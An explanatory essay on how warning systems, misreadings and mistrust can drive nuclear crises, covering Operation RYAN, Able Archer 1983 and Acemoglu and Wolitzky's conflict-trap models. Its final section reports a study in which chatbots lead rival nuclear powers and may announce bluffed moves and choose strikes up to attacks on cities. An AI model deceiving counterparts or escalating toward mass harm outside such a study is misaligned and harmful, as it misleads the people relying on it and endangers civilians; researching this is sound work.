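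Heinemann and colleagues tested the theory of global games with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 15. Players chose between a safe payment, which was either 20 or 50 points, and a risky option. The risky option paid Y, a number between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer players were needed. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in 12 each player saw only a private reading within 10 points of it. Choosing the risky option is like waiting in the strike game, because it pays well only if others choose it too.

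Most players took the risk whenever Y, or their reading of it, was above some level. The table shows the value of Y at which the risky option began to succeed under the most common rule for how many players had to choose it.

| Safe payment | Theory, private readings | Observed, private readings | Observed, everyone saw Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

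Players behaved much as the theory predicts when the safe payment was 20, but were considerably more willing to rely on each other than it predicts when the payment was 50. Seeing the same information made them slightly more willing, lowering the level at which they relied on each other by about 2.5 points across all versions. It did not make the outcome harder to predict, even though the theory allows several equilibria when players share information.

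The earlier experiments that Heinemann and colleagues review had mixed results. Van Huyck and colleagues found that pairs of players reached the best joint outcome even under unfavourable conditions, but groups of 14 to 16 did so only after they had seen coordination succeed in other versions of the game. Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found that players settled on the risk-dominant outcome whether their information was public or private.

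None of these players could attack each other. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) ran a first-strike game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far and most future income, and can no longer strike back. The attacker gains nothing except safety. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that up to 80 per cent of subjects still struck. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no pure nastiness, though subjects strongly feared it. Mutual trust considerably reduced hostility.

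Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, reached a similar conclusion with a game in which a player can give up a small amount to inflict a larger loss on the other. A significant share of participants attacked simply because the other player could attack them. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, confirmed with 176 participants that fear, not spite, drove such attacks. People attacked at about the same rate whether or not the opponent belonged to their own group, although the groups were arbitrary and created for the experiment.

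The payoffs may explain part of this. If a player loses 1 by striking and 10 by being struck, and striking makes a player safe, Ellsberg's formula gives a threshold of only 1/10. The players knew the rules and had no faulty sensors, but did not know what sort of person they were facing. Their behaviour therefore supports Baliga and Sjöström's account of private hostility more directly than it supports the theory of small measurement errors.

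Abbink and colleagues added an arms race. In each of 12 rounds, players earned a few Australian dollars and could spend one on a "rocket". For $1.50, a player with more rockets could wipe out the other's past earnings and 90 per cent of their future ones. If both had the same number, a strike by either ruined both. Players struck much less often when they couldn't see each other's rockets, which makes sense because attacking then risked self-destruction. They did not buy significantly fewer rockets, however. Players also struck less often when they had to bargain with each other over their earnings.

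Giving one player a head start of half a rocket sharply increased strikes. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, inequality can help to keep the peace, but only if the weaker side can still do serious damage to an attacker. In this game the better-armed player could strike without suffering any retaliation, so the result does not contradict their finding.

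## When one side's alert becomes the other side's evidence

In the equilibrium models, both sides reason correctly and may still go to war. Two warning systems can also produce a belief spiral by mistakenly counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose A's system picks up a false signal and A puts its forces on higher alert. B's system detects this and treats it as a sign that A may attack, so B raises its own alert. A's system then treats B's alert as new evidence that B is about to attack, although B was only reacting to A.

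### One false signal, counted four times

Suppose each side initially puts the odds that the other will attack at 1:100. In ordinary times, a state preparing to attack would raise its alert 90 per cent of the time, and a peaceful state 30 per cent of the time. An unexpected alert therefore triples the odds of attack (90/30 = 3), just as an alarm multiplied them by d/f in the earlier example. The false signal that starts the process also triples the odds.

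| Event | A's odds that B will attack | B's odds that A will attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the false signal | 1:100 | 1:100 |
| A picks up the signal and raises its alert | 3:100 | 1:100 |
| B detects A's alert and raises its own | 3:100 | 3:100 |
| A counts B's alert and raises its own again | 9:100 | 3:100 |
| B counts A's second alert and responds | 9:100 | 9:100 |
| A counts B's second alert and responds | 27:100 | 9:100 |
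| B counts A's third alert and responds | 27:100 | 27:100 |
| A counts B's third alert | 81:100 | 27:100 |

A's threshold for striking is odds of 1:2, or 50:100. Its odds are now 81:100, a probability of about 45 per cent. At that probability, waiting is worth −45 to A and striking −38, so A strikes. The only event independent of the two systems was one false signal, which led A to multiply its odds by 3 four times.

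The factor of 3 was right for an unprompted alert. But once A's forces are on alert, a peaceful B is likely to raise its alert too. If it would do so 90 per cent of the time, as often as a B preparing to attack, the factor is 90/90, or 1. A then learns nothing about B's plans from B's alert, and A's odds stay at 3:100.

A now has no reason to raise its alert again. B sees only the first alert, so its odds stay at 3:100 as well. Either side can stop the spiral by avoiding the mistake.

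### What A has to know about B

To recognise B's alert as a response, A's system has to establish that B could see A's alert and that B's alert began afterwards. It also needs an estimate of how often a peaceful B responds to an alert the size of A's, and of what B would do differently if it were preparing to attack.

It also has to know what A's own forces have been doing, which is hard because some of their movements may be secret. The best evidence of this is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015. The review examined US intelligence on Soviet fears of attack in the early 1980s. Many US officials told the Board that they had been unable to match secret US activity with Soviet activity that might have been a response.

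The next table shows how much A's conclusion depends on its estimate of B's usual behaviour. In each row, A starts at odds of 3:100 after its false signal, and B would raise its alert 90 per cent of the time if it were preparing to attack.

| How often A's system thinks a peaceful B would respond to A's alert | Factor for each alert by B | A's odds after one alert by B | A's odds after three |
|---|---|---|---|
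| 90% | 1 | 3:100 | 3:100 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 3.6:100 | 5.2:100 |
| 30% | 3 | 9:100 | 81:100 |
| 5% | 18 | 54:100 | 175:1 |

In the third row, A's system has no model of how B responds to A, so it uses the figure for ordinary times, and B has to raise its alert three times before A strikes. In the last row, the system's model is wrong. Perhaps it was trained on data from years in which B ignored A's exercises, so it assigns a very low probability to a response from a peaceful B. A single alert by B now takes A past its threshold, so using this model is worse than having no model.

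A model can also understate the threat. If B is preparing to attack but A's system treats B's every move as a response to A, the odds stay at 3:100. A rival that knew this could wait for one of A's alerts and then prepare an attack, because A's system would mistake the preparations for a response to the alert.

The number of alert levels limits how far such a spiral can go. According to the Board, Soviet forces had four levels of readiness at the start of 1983, so they could move up three times. Three increases are enough to take A from 3:100 to 81:100, although real increases would not all be equally alarming. In January 1983 Moscow added a special condition that it could declare at any level if a surprise attack was already in progress.

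### Coupled alerts, 1962 and 1973

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that each superpower had connected its sensors so closely to its forces that it would quickly detect an alert on the other side and could go on alert in response. He compared the danger to the mobilisations of 1914. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, was more concerned with the last few minutes before a launch. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he warned that both sides had come to rely on launch on warning, which left leaders very little time to find out whether a warning was false.

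The two best-known US alerts of the Cold War do not fit Bracken's picture well. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for imminent nuclear war. Its commander, General Thomas Power, addressed the force over an uncoded channel that Soviet listeners could pick up. The United States also sent signals it had not planned as part of the crisis. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* mentions an ill-timed intercontinental missile test from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California at the height of the crisis. A Soviet warning system that added up every sign of US preparation would have found many.

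In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other put forces on alert. Soviet airborne divisions were on alert when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. US officials took the alert and the letter as a threat to send troops, and put US forces around the world on DEFCON 3. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked with the Politburo during the crisis, later wrote that the US alert surprised and angered the Politburo's members. Some wanted to mobilise in return, but Brezhnev preferred not to respond, and the crisis soon eased.

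Soviet forces took some precautions in both crises but did not match the US alerts. The Board noted that, as of 1984, US intelligence had not seen a "force-wide" Soviet alert since the Second World War. The dangerous case in Bracken's argument, in which both sides are on high alert and reacting to each other, therefore seems never to have occurred. That is reassuring about how the two governments behaved, but it leaves no direct evidence of what would have happened if both had gone to high alert.

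### Operation RYAN

The nearest precedent for automated threat assessment comes from the Soviet Union. Fischer (1997), in a study published by the CIA, describes how Soviet intelligence went on alert in 1981 to watch for US preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The programme, known as RYAN or VRYAN from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, combined a worldwide search for signs of an impending attack with a computer model that compared Soviet and US strength.

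Most of what is public about the computer model comes from the Board's review. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979, after telling the Politburo that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without one. The model held 40,000 weighted items of data. The Board did not know what the items were, but said they reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo received monthly reports.

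The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of US power, which it fixed at 100.

| Soviet score | What the KGB took it to mean |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against a US first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would then launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks. But the Board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results. The Board also did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

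These numbers measured Soviet strength relative to the United States, not the probability of an attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. In terms of the running example, they estimated how well a US first strike would work, which affects F, but largely ignored V, the value of peace to the United States. A rival strong enough to win may still not want to attack. The model's threshold also didn't separate preemption from preventive war, because a low score showed that the Soviet Union was falling behind, not that an attack was imminent.

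The Soviet view of new US missiles in Europe resembles the mistake in the odds example. NATO justified the missiles as an answer to Soviet SS-20s, but the Board thought Soviet analysts may have seen them as another step towards a first strike. If so, the analysts treated a response to their own side's weapons as independent evidence of hostile intent. They also seem to have overestimated the range of the Pershing II. Its range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. With that range, the missile might have left Moscow only about eight minutes' warning.

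The Board suspected that the model appealed to experienced Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, and it seemed to turn a confusing question into a scientific measurement. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes a skeptical ally, the East German foreign intelligence chief Markus Wolf, warning that Soviet computer projects might never become reality.

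### When headquarters asks for alarming reports

The search for warning signs depended on KGB officers in foreign capitals. The fullest account of their orders is a February 1983 telegram in which Moscow told the KGB's London office to look for preparations for a nuclear attack and explained which signs to report. The double agent Oleg Gordievsky published the telegram in 1991 (Unredacted, 2014).

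The list of signs grew long. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue from 1984 or 1985 with 292 indicators, many of them in and around government buildings in Washington, including the White House car park. Other instructions covered banks, post offices, slaughterhouses, blood drives, flows of money and gold on Wall Street, and the movement of rare paintings.

With a list this long, some indicators will appear even in a peaceful week. If each of the 292 had a 5 per cent chance of appearing for an innocent reason in any two weeks, about 15 would appear on average, so a report of 15 would be no cause for alarm. Analysts would need to know how many indicators normally appear and which become more common before an attack.

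Moscow did ask for one useful kind of evidence. From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. Such reports can let analysts compare alarming weeks with quiet ones, but the London office often missed its deadlines, and Moscow praised it for alarming reports.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the result as a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports, and the reports made them more worried. Officers in London did not believe an attack was imminent, but they sent whatever seemed to fit. A British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. When the office reported a local campaign for blood donors, Moscow singled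 out the item as especially interesting.

These messages usually reached Moscow without their sources or context, so analysts there could not tell a newspaper story from secret intelligence. They also could not tell how many reports existed only because Moscow had asked for them. Suppose an officer who has to send something will find an alarming item 95 per cent of the time if war is coming and 90 per cent of the time if it is not. Each such report should multiply the odds of war by only about 1.06. If headquarters triples the odds for each one, four reports turn odds of 1:100 into 81:100, when they should be about 1.2:100.

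This loop ran inside one government and did not require the United States to do anything unusual. Software could produce the same problem if it searched for signs of attack and its designers rewarded it for finding them. A program that processed thousands of newspaper stories based on one original report would have to avoid counting them as independent evidence.

Sources disagree about how well RYAN worked by late 1983. Miles (2020) concludes from Warsaw Pact archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that it was "nowhere near operational" that November. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's statement that the KGB put its computer model into use in 1979. The two may partly be describing different things, because the KGB could have run a model of the balance of power without a finished system for collecting warning signs. The date of the 292-item catalogue fits Miles's view that the KGB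 was still building that system.

### Able Archer

NATO's annual Able Archer exercise practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise took place in early November, when East-West relations were very poor and Soviet forces had recently shot down a Korean airliner. Headquarters staff simulated the move from peace to general alert, which earlier exercises had not done. According to the Board, some US aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Jones and colleagues add that the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence during the larger series of manoeuvres that included Able Archer.

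The Soviet reaction was stronger than in earlier years. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November these forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Soviet intelligence flew more than 36 missions, and Moscow told its officers in Western Europe to look for signs of an attack.

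The US account comes largely from Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. The National Security Archive's *Editorial Note*, a copy of a censored appendix to an official US history, contains his 1989 memorandum about the events. On 5 November he read a report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready within 30 minutes. If the order applied everywhere in East Germany, it covered at least 108 aircraft.

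The US commander asked whether to raise the real forces' alert level as well as the simulated one. Perroots advised against it because there was not enough evidence. Four weeks later, a second report showed that the Soviet air army in Poland had also been on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that the two reports together were much more ominous, and that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had seen both at the time.

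A US alert might have looked like what Moscow was watching for. NATO's exercise had reached a simulated stage called State Orange, and according to Perroots, who cited Gordievsky, KGB analysts had predicted that a real attack would begin from that stage. Soviet planners also had reason to suspect exercises because, as the Board noted, their own war plans had long included a Warsaw Pact attack on NATO that began under cover of a training exercise.

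### A near miss or a myth?

The Board believed the Soviets were "genuinely worried" by Able Archer and that at least some of their forces were preparing to preempt or counter a NATO attack. It thought the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger". Jones and colleagues, who fought for twelve years to have the Board's review released, consider it the strongest evidence that the danger was real. They suggest that Perroots's decision may have ended the war scare.

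Fischer also thinks that Soviet fears in this period were probably genuine. The National Security Archive (2018) quotes an article from after the exercise in which the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment". But this was a public statement, and Ustinov had obvious reasons to make NATO look dangerous.

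Miles finds that Warsaw Pact observers were not worried about the exercise. In a later article for War on the Rocks, Miles argues that US documents cannot settle what Soviet leaders believed, and that only evidence from the Eastern bloc can. This is a serious objection to the Board's review, which relied on US and British interviews and intelligence files. Those sources are good evidence of what Soviet forces did but much weaker evidence of why they did it.

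Some US officials had doubts at the time. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, concluded that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate military confrontation and were more worried that the balance of power would turn against them in five to ten years. Intelligence officials who responded to Perroots's memorandum pointed out that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone to such a high state of alert. Some analysts thought the Soviets wanted the United States to notice their activities and soften its policy. According to the official history, the Soviet military did react unusually, but the reason remains unclear.

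The absence of a wider alert is evidence against a serious fear of war only if US intelligence would have detected such an alert, which the Board doubted. When US analysts had no information about a unit's readiness, they assumed it had not changed. They also missed the suspension of flights for about a week, partly because it overlapped with a weekend and a Soviet holiday.

The idea that it was all propaganda has problems too. Propaganda works only if somebody notices it, and the Soviets ordered many of their precautions in secret. Some measures in the wider war scare were also expensive. In 1984, for example, the Soviet military did not send its trucks to help with the harvest. CIA director William Casey told President Reagan that such costs made Soviet expressions of concern more credible.

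Soviet forces could have taken these precautions without their leaders expecting an attack. Arming some aircraft is far less drastic than starting a war, so it can be sensible even when an attack is much less likely. In the running example, A might well raise its alert at odds of 3:100, but it should not strike until they pass 50:100. The air alert is good evidence that somebody in the Soviet command thought an attack was possible, but weak evidence that anyone with authority over nuclear weapons was close to ordering a first strike.

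The Board most strongly criticized how US analysts dealt with this uncertainty. In their official estimate of May 1984, the analysts declared that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and that each Soviet action had a military or political purpose "sufficient to explain it". Explaining each sign separately can discard evidence that would be significant when taken together, which is the reverse of double counting. The Board wanted analysts to set out several possible explanations and, for each, to estimate a rough probability and assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it.

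### Why the alerts did not spiral

In 1962, 1973 and 1983, one side did not match the other's alert, which is enough to stop the spiral in the example. The reasons were different each time. Brezhnev knew about the US alert of 1973 and, on Israelyan's account, decided not to respond. Perroots saw only part of the Soviet alert of 1983, and the Board called the resulting advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". In 1962 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range nuclear weapons than the United States, so its leaders may have thought that a matching alert would only increase the danger. If so, alerts were strategic substitutes in this case.

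Three cases are too few to show that such spirals are rare. Even if each alert had a 50 per cent chance of setting one off, there would be a one in eight chance that none of the three did. The historical record is also biased, because a spiral that ended in nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

Better intelligence would not necessarily have made 1983 safer. Perroots worried that even with better information, another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert unless Washington supplied a timely assessment of what the Soviets were doing. Software that combined the reports from East Germany and Poland within hours would have shown the more ominous picture while there was still time to act. It would have made restraint more likely only if it had also identified NATO's own exercise as the probable cause.

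## How one misreading can cause lasting conflict

The alerts between A and B spiraled only because A mistakenly treated B's response as independent evidence. But two sides that reason correctly can also stay hostile for years, just because one of them misread a single peaceful act and the other doesn't know about the misreading.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that contribute to lasting conflict. Mistrust is one side's doubt about what its rival wants or can do. Misperception is misreading what the rival has done. Misunderstanding is when a side doesn't know how the rival read its actions, or how much the rival now trusts it. One example they give is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. A government that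 didn't realise its rival had read an act this way would probably see the rival's reaction as unprovoked.

### Taking turns

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one side moves first in each period, acting peacefully or with hostility. The other side gets a report of the act and responds. They swap roles in the next period. Each side is either normal or aggressive. A normal side prefers peace with a peaceful rival and hostility with a hostile one, while an aggressive side is always hostile. The responding side misreads a peaceful first act as hostile with probability π, but neither side ever misreads a hostile act as peaceful.

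The model sets the payoff from mutual peace at 1 and from mutual hostility at 0. A side gets g if it is hostile to a peaceful rival and −l if it is peaceful to a hostile one. In the running example, V is 60 points above W, F is 40 above W, and S is 40 below it, so g and l are both 40/60, or 2/3. Only these ratios matter, so the same numbers can describe lower-stakes decisions, such as putting bombers on alert.

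Suppose A moves first, and let m be the probability, in A's eyes, that B is aggressive. If A is hostile, B sees this and responds in kind, so A gets −60. If A is peaceful, it gets 0 when B is normal and reads the act correctly, and −100 otherwise. A should therefore act peacefully if

**100 × [1 − (1−π)(1−m)] ≤ 60.**

If π is 1 per cent, this holds as long as m is below about 60 per cent.

This limit is much higher than the strike threshold of 1/3, because a hostile first act never surprises the rival and F does not enter the calculation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that taking turns makes peace easier when misreadings are rare. The side that responds still has a threshold of 1/3, since it is reacting to an act the rival has already taken.

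### When both sides see the mistake

Suppose A and B are both normal, but each initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is aggressive. A acts peacefully in the first period, but B misreads the act as hostile. An aggressive A would always look hostile and a normal A would do so only 1 per cent of the time, so B multiplies its odds that A is aggressive by 100, from 5:95 to 500:95, which is a probability of 84 per cent. B responds with hostility, and is hostile again when it moves first in the second period.

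If A knows what B saw, it expects this hostility whether B is normal or aggressive, so A learns nothing from it and still puts the chance that B is aggressive at 5 per cent. In the third period A acts peacefully again, and B has a 99 per cent chance of reading the act correctly. If it does, B knows that A is normal, because aggressive sides never act peacefully in this model, and peace can return. If B misreads this act too, A tries again when it next moves first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal sides will always end up at peace in this version.

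### When only one side sees it

Now suppose A doesn't know how B read its first act. If B looks hostile in the second period, there are three possible explanations. B may be aggressive, which A thought 5 per cent likely at the start. B may be normal but have misread A's act. Or B may be normal and have acted peacefully, but A misread that. The chance that a normal B would look hostile for one of the last two reasons is about 2 per cent, so A's belief that B is aggressive rises to about 73 per cent.

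| Period | What happens | A's belief that B is aggressive | B's belief that A is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | A acts peacefully, but B misreads it | 5% | 84% |
| 2 | B moves first and is hostile | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | A moves first and is hostile | 73% | 84% |
| All later periods | Both are hostile | 73% | 84% |

Both beliefs are above the limit of 60 per cent, so neither side risks a peaceful first move. The beliefs also stop changing, because each side now expects hostility from a normal opponent as well as an aggressive one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap.

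The table assumes that A doesn't see B's response in the first period. Seeing it would make matters worse, because a normal B would retaliate only if it had misread A's act, which has a 1 per cent chance. A's belief would then rise to 84 per cent instead of 73.

In this example, permanent conflict arises only if B misreads the first act. If B reads it correctly, B knows for good that A is normal and acts peacefully whenever B moves first. A may misread B once or twice, but will eventually learn that B is normal too. The chance of permanent conflict between two normal sides is therefore 1 per cent. This result assumes that a side's character never changes. Real governments change, and a new one may have to earn trust again.

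To escape the trap, A needs to know how B read its act, but B doesn't need to know that A knows. If A's software correctly inferred that B's system had reported a hostile act, A would see B's hostility as a reaction and try peace again. Evidence twice as likely to appear when B was normal as when B was aggressive would be enough, because it would lower A's belief that B was aggressive from 73 to 57 per cent. Modelling the rival's warning system could therefore help to restore peace, as could a hotline or an exchange of data. But if the software wrongly attributed an aggressive rival's behaviour to a misreading, A would lose 40 points each time it acted peacefully towards that rival.

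### When memory is short

Conflict can end if the people in charge know little about how it began. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models groups whose members remember only the most recent act. Each member responds to the other group's latest act, makes the first move in the next exchange and is then replaced. In this model, spirals of conflict caused by misreadings eventually bring about their own end.

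In the simplest version, members know how many periods have passed but not what happened in them. The longer the two groups have dealt with each other, the more chances there have been for a misreading, and the less members can infer about either group's character from their present hostility.

| Peaceful acts that someone could have misread | Belief that the rival is aggressive, after seeing hostility |
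|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 57% |

After four chances for a misreading, the belief is below 60 per cent, so whoever moves first in the fifth period acts peacefully despite the hostility. The count then starts again, because everyone knows that a normal side would have been peaceful in that period. The two sides therefore try peace every fourth period, and a new misreading can start another conflict at any time.

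Short memory allows conflicts to end but also erases trust, so in the running example at least one of two normal sides is hostile in about 2.5 per cent of periods, however long they have known each other. With full memory, there is a 1 per cent chance of permanent conflict, but otherwise the two sides eventually reach lasting peace. A warning system with complete records would be closer to the full-memory case, so it might cause fewer conflicts but make them harder to end.

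Acemoglu and Wolitzky see this kind of cycle in Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 to 1902. After four decades of relative peace, conflict returned in the 1940s and led to the civil war known as La Violencia. Conservatives interpreted rioting in Bogotá as a Liberal move against them and escalated. The parties agreed to share power in 1957, even though hard-liners still led the negotiations. The intervals between these wars were irregular, which fits a version of the model in which members don't know how many periods have passed. But the Conservatives also feared that the Liberals would soon be popular enough to exclude them from power permanently, which gave them a motive for preventive war even without any misreading.

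### Why rarer errors do not remove the danger

When memory is short, conflict between normal sides doesn't disappear as misreadings become rarer, because each misreading becomes stronger evidence of bad intent. If a normal side almost never looks hostile, a side that does look hostile is probably aggressive. More chances for error then have to pass before anyone will risk peace again.

| Chance of misreading a peaceful act | Belief after one misreading | How often the sides try peace again | Share of periods with hostility between normal sides |
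|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | Every 4 periods | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | Every 36 periods | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | Every 358 periods | 1.8% |

Making errors a hundred times rarer reduces hostility by less than a third, and further improvement would have almost no effect. With full memory, greater accuracy makes a permanent trap less likely, since only a misreading of the first act can cause one. But a higher error rate can also help the sides recover. If the chance of misreading were 2 per cent instead of 1, A's belief after seeing B's hostility would rise only to 57 per cent, and A would try peace in the third period.

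Reducing initial mistrust helps more than reducing misreadings. If each side initially saw a 1 per cent chance that the other was aggressive, a single misreading at the original error rate would raise that estimate to only about 50 per cent, and the next first move would still be peaceful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that conflict disappears if both mistrust and misreading approach zero, but not if only misreading does.

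The political scientist Andrew Kydd was more optimistic. In a 2005 book, he studied states that receive imperfect signals of each other's character and then play a security dilemma once. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Kydd concluded that "tragic" spirals between states that only want security probably make up a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improves.

The running example gives a similar result for a single encounter. If each side has a 5 per cent chance of being aggressive and a 1 per cent chance of misreading a peaceful act, about 8 per cent of hostile encounters are between two normal sides. If the chance of misreading is 0.1 per cent, the share is below 1 per cent. But over many periods with short memory, the shares are about 19 and 14 per cent, and the share barely falls further as misreadings become rarer still. The disagreement is therefore mostly about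 whether one misreading can affect what happens later, which it probably can between rivals that watch each other for decades.

Better signals can even increase hostility in a single encounter. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit the political scientist James Fearon with the point that "so-so signals" can be the worst. Suppose B still has 5 per cent mistrust and sees what looks like a hostile act. If B misreads 12 per cent of peaceful acts, its belief that A is aggressive rises only to about 30 per cent. This is below 1/3, so B ignores the signal and never retaliates by mistake. If better sensors cut the error rate to 10 per cent, the belief rises to about 34 per cent and B retaliates, so it responds with hostility to one in ten peaceful acts. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it responds with hostility to only one in a hundred.

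A warning system just good enough for leaders to act on may cause more mistaken retaliation than a poor or an excellent one. B is not necessarily better off with the worst sensors, though, because it loses 40 points when it ignores an aggressive A.

### What short-sighted players miss

The conflict trap depends heavily on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's simplifying assumption that each side cares only about the current period. In the trap, A thinks there is a 73 per cent chance that B is aggressive. Acting peacefully would give A an expected payoff of about −73, which is about 13 points lower than the −60 from hostility. But it would also have a 27 per cent chance of restoring peace, which would add 60 points in the next period alone, an expected gain of about 16. If A cared as much about the next period as about this one, it would probably act peacefully.

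Kydd found a similar benefit in a game that two sides play twice. A peaceful first move can be worthwhile even when mistrust is too high for peace in a single round, because a normal rival may respond peacefully in the second. In the trap, B has less reason than A to try this, since its belief is 84 per cent, and each side may prefer to wait for the other to take the risk.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that leaders could end a lasting conflict by looking further ahead or by choosing acts that are hard to misread. They give the example of Nelson Mandela wearing the jersey of South Africa's national rugby team at the 1995 World Cup, a gesture that white South Africans could hardly mistake for hostility. Many people still associated the team with apartheid at the time.

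In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one peaceful act proves that a side is normal. Military rivals have reason to be more suspicious, because a real aggressor could fake such an act. Kydd (1997) observes in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* that an aggressive state would readily copy a concession with no military importance. A persuasive concession therefore has to carry some risk, but not so much that it is too dangerous for a state that only wants security. In Kydd's model, an arms build-up can also rationally increase a rival's fear, without any psychological bias. Weak states, and states that would suffer badly from an arms race or war, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm.

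There is little direct evidence of how often states misread each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say the likelihood of misreading is less well understood than mistrust, and speculate that it may be higher for covert and cyber operations, which are harder to observe. They also cite a study by DellaVigna and colleagues of Croatian villages that could receive Serbian radio. Residents heard nationalist broadcasts meant for Serbs, voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists and painted more anti-Serbian graffiti. The study supports the idea that distrust can grow when people overhear messages meant for others, but it falls far short of testing the model.

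### From lasting mistrust to a first strike

Rivals can repeat alerts, deployments, patrols and probes of each other's defences many times, so the model fits these reasonably well. It doesn't fit a nuclear first strike, which may leave no next period in which to learn it was a mistake. A first strike may also destroy much of the victim's ability to respond, whereas the model assumes the rival can always answer a hostile first move.

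Lasting mistrust can still make a strike more likely by changing how leaders interpret a later alarm. Suppose an aggressive B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking in any hour of a severe crisis, and a normal B would never attack. If A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is aggressive, the prior probability of attack in that hour is 5 in a million. An alarm from the satellite system described earlier, which multiplies the odds by 9,900, raises this to about 5 per cent, and A should wait.

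If an old misreading has left A 73 per cent sure that B is aggressive, A's prior probability of an attack is 73 in a million. The same alarm now implies about a 42 per cent chance of attack. That is above A's strike threshold, so A strikes, even if the alarm is false and the original misreading happened years before the crisis.

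## What AI models do in simulated crises

The argument so far has assumed particular ways that A's and B's software might reason. Researchers cannot test one country's real warning system against another's, but they can put existing AI models in charge of imaginary states and observe what the models do. Nearly all of these experiments use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, because they can write out a prediction of a rival's move before choosing their own.

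### Nuclear crises between chatbots

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three companies have since released newer models. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both models went through three steps before either saw the other's move. A model first assessed the crisis, its rival's credibility and how well the rival could predict the model's own moves. It then forecast the rival's next move and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced a move, which could be a bluff, and chose its real one. Each model could see what its rival had announced and done over the previous five turns, and any large deceptions before that, but not the rival's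 private reasoning.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. They saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne scored each option from −95 to 1,000 and used the scores to measure how far off the forecasts were.

| Model | Average error, in points | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
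|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

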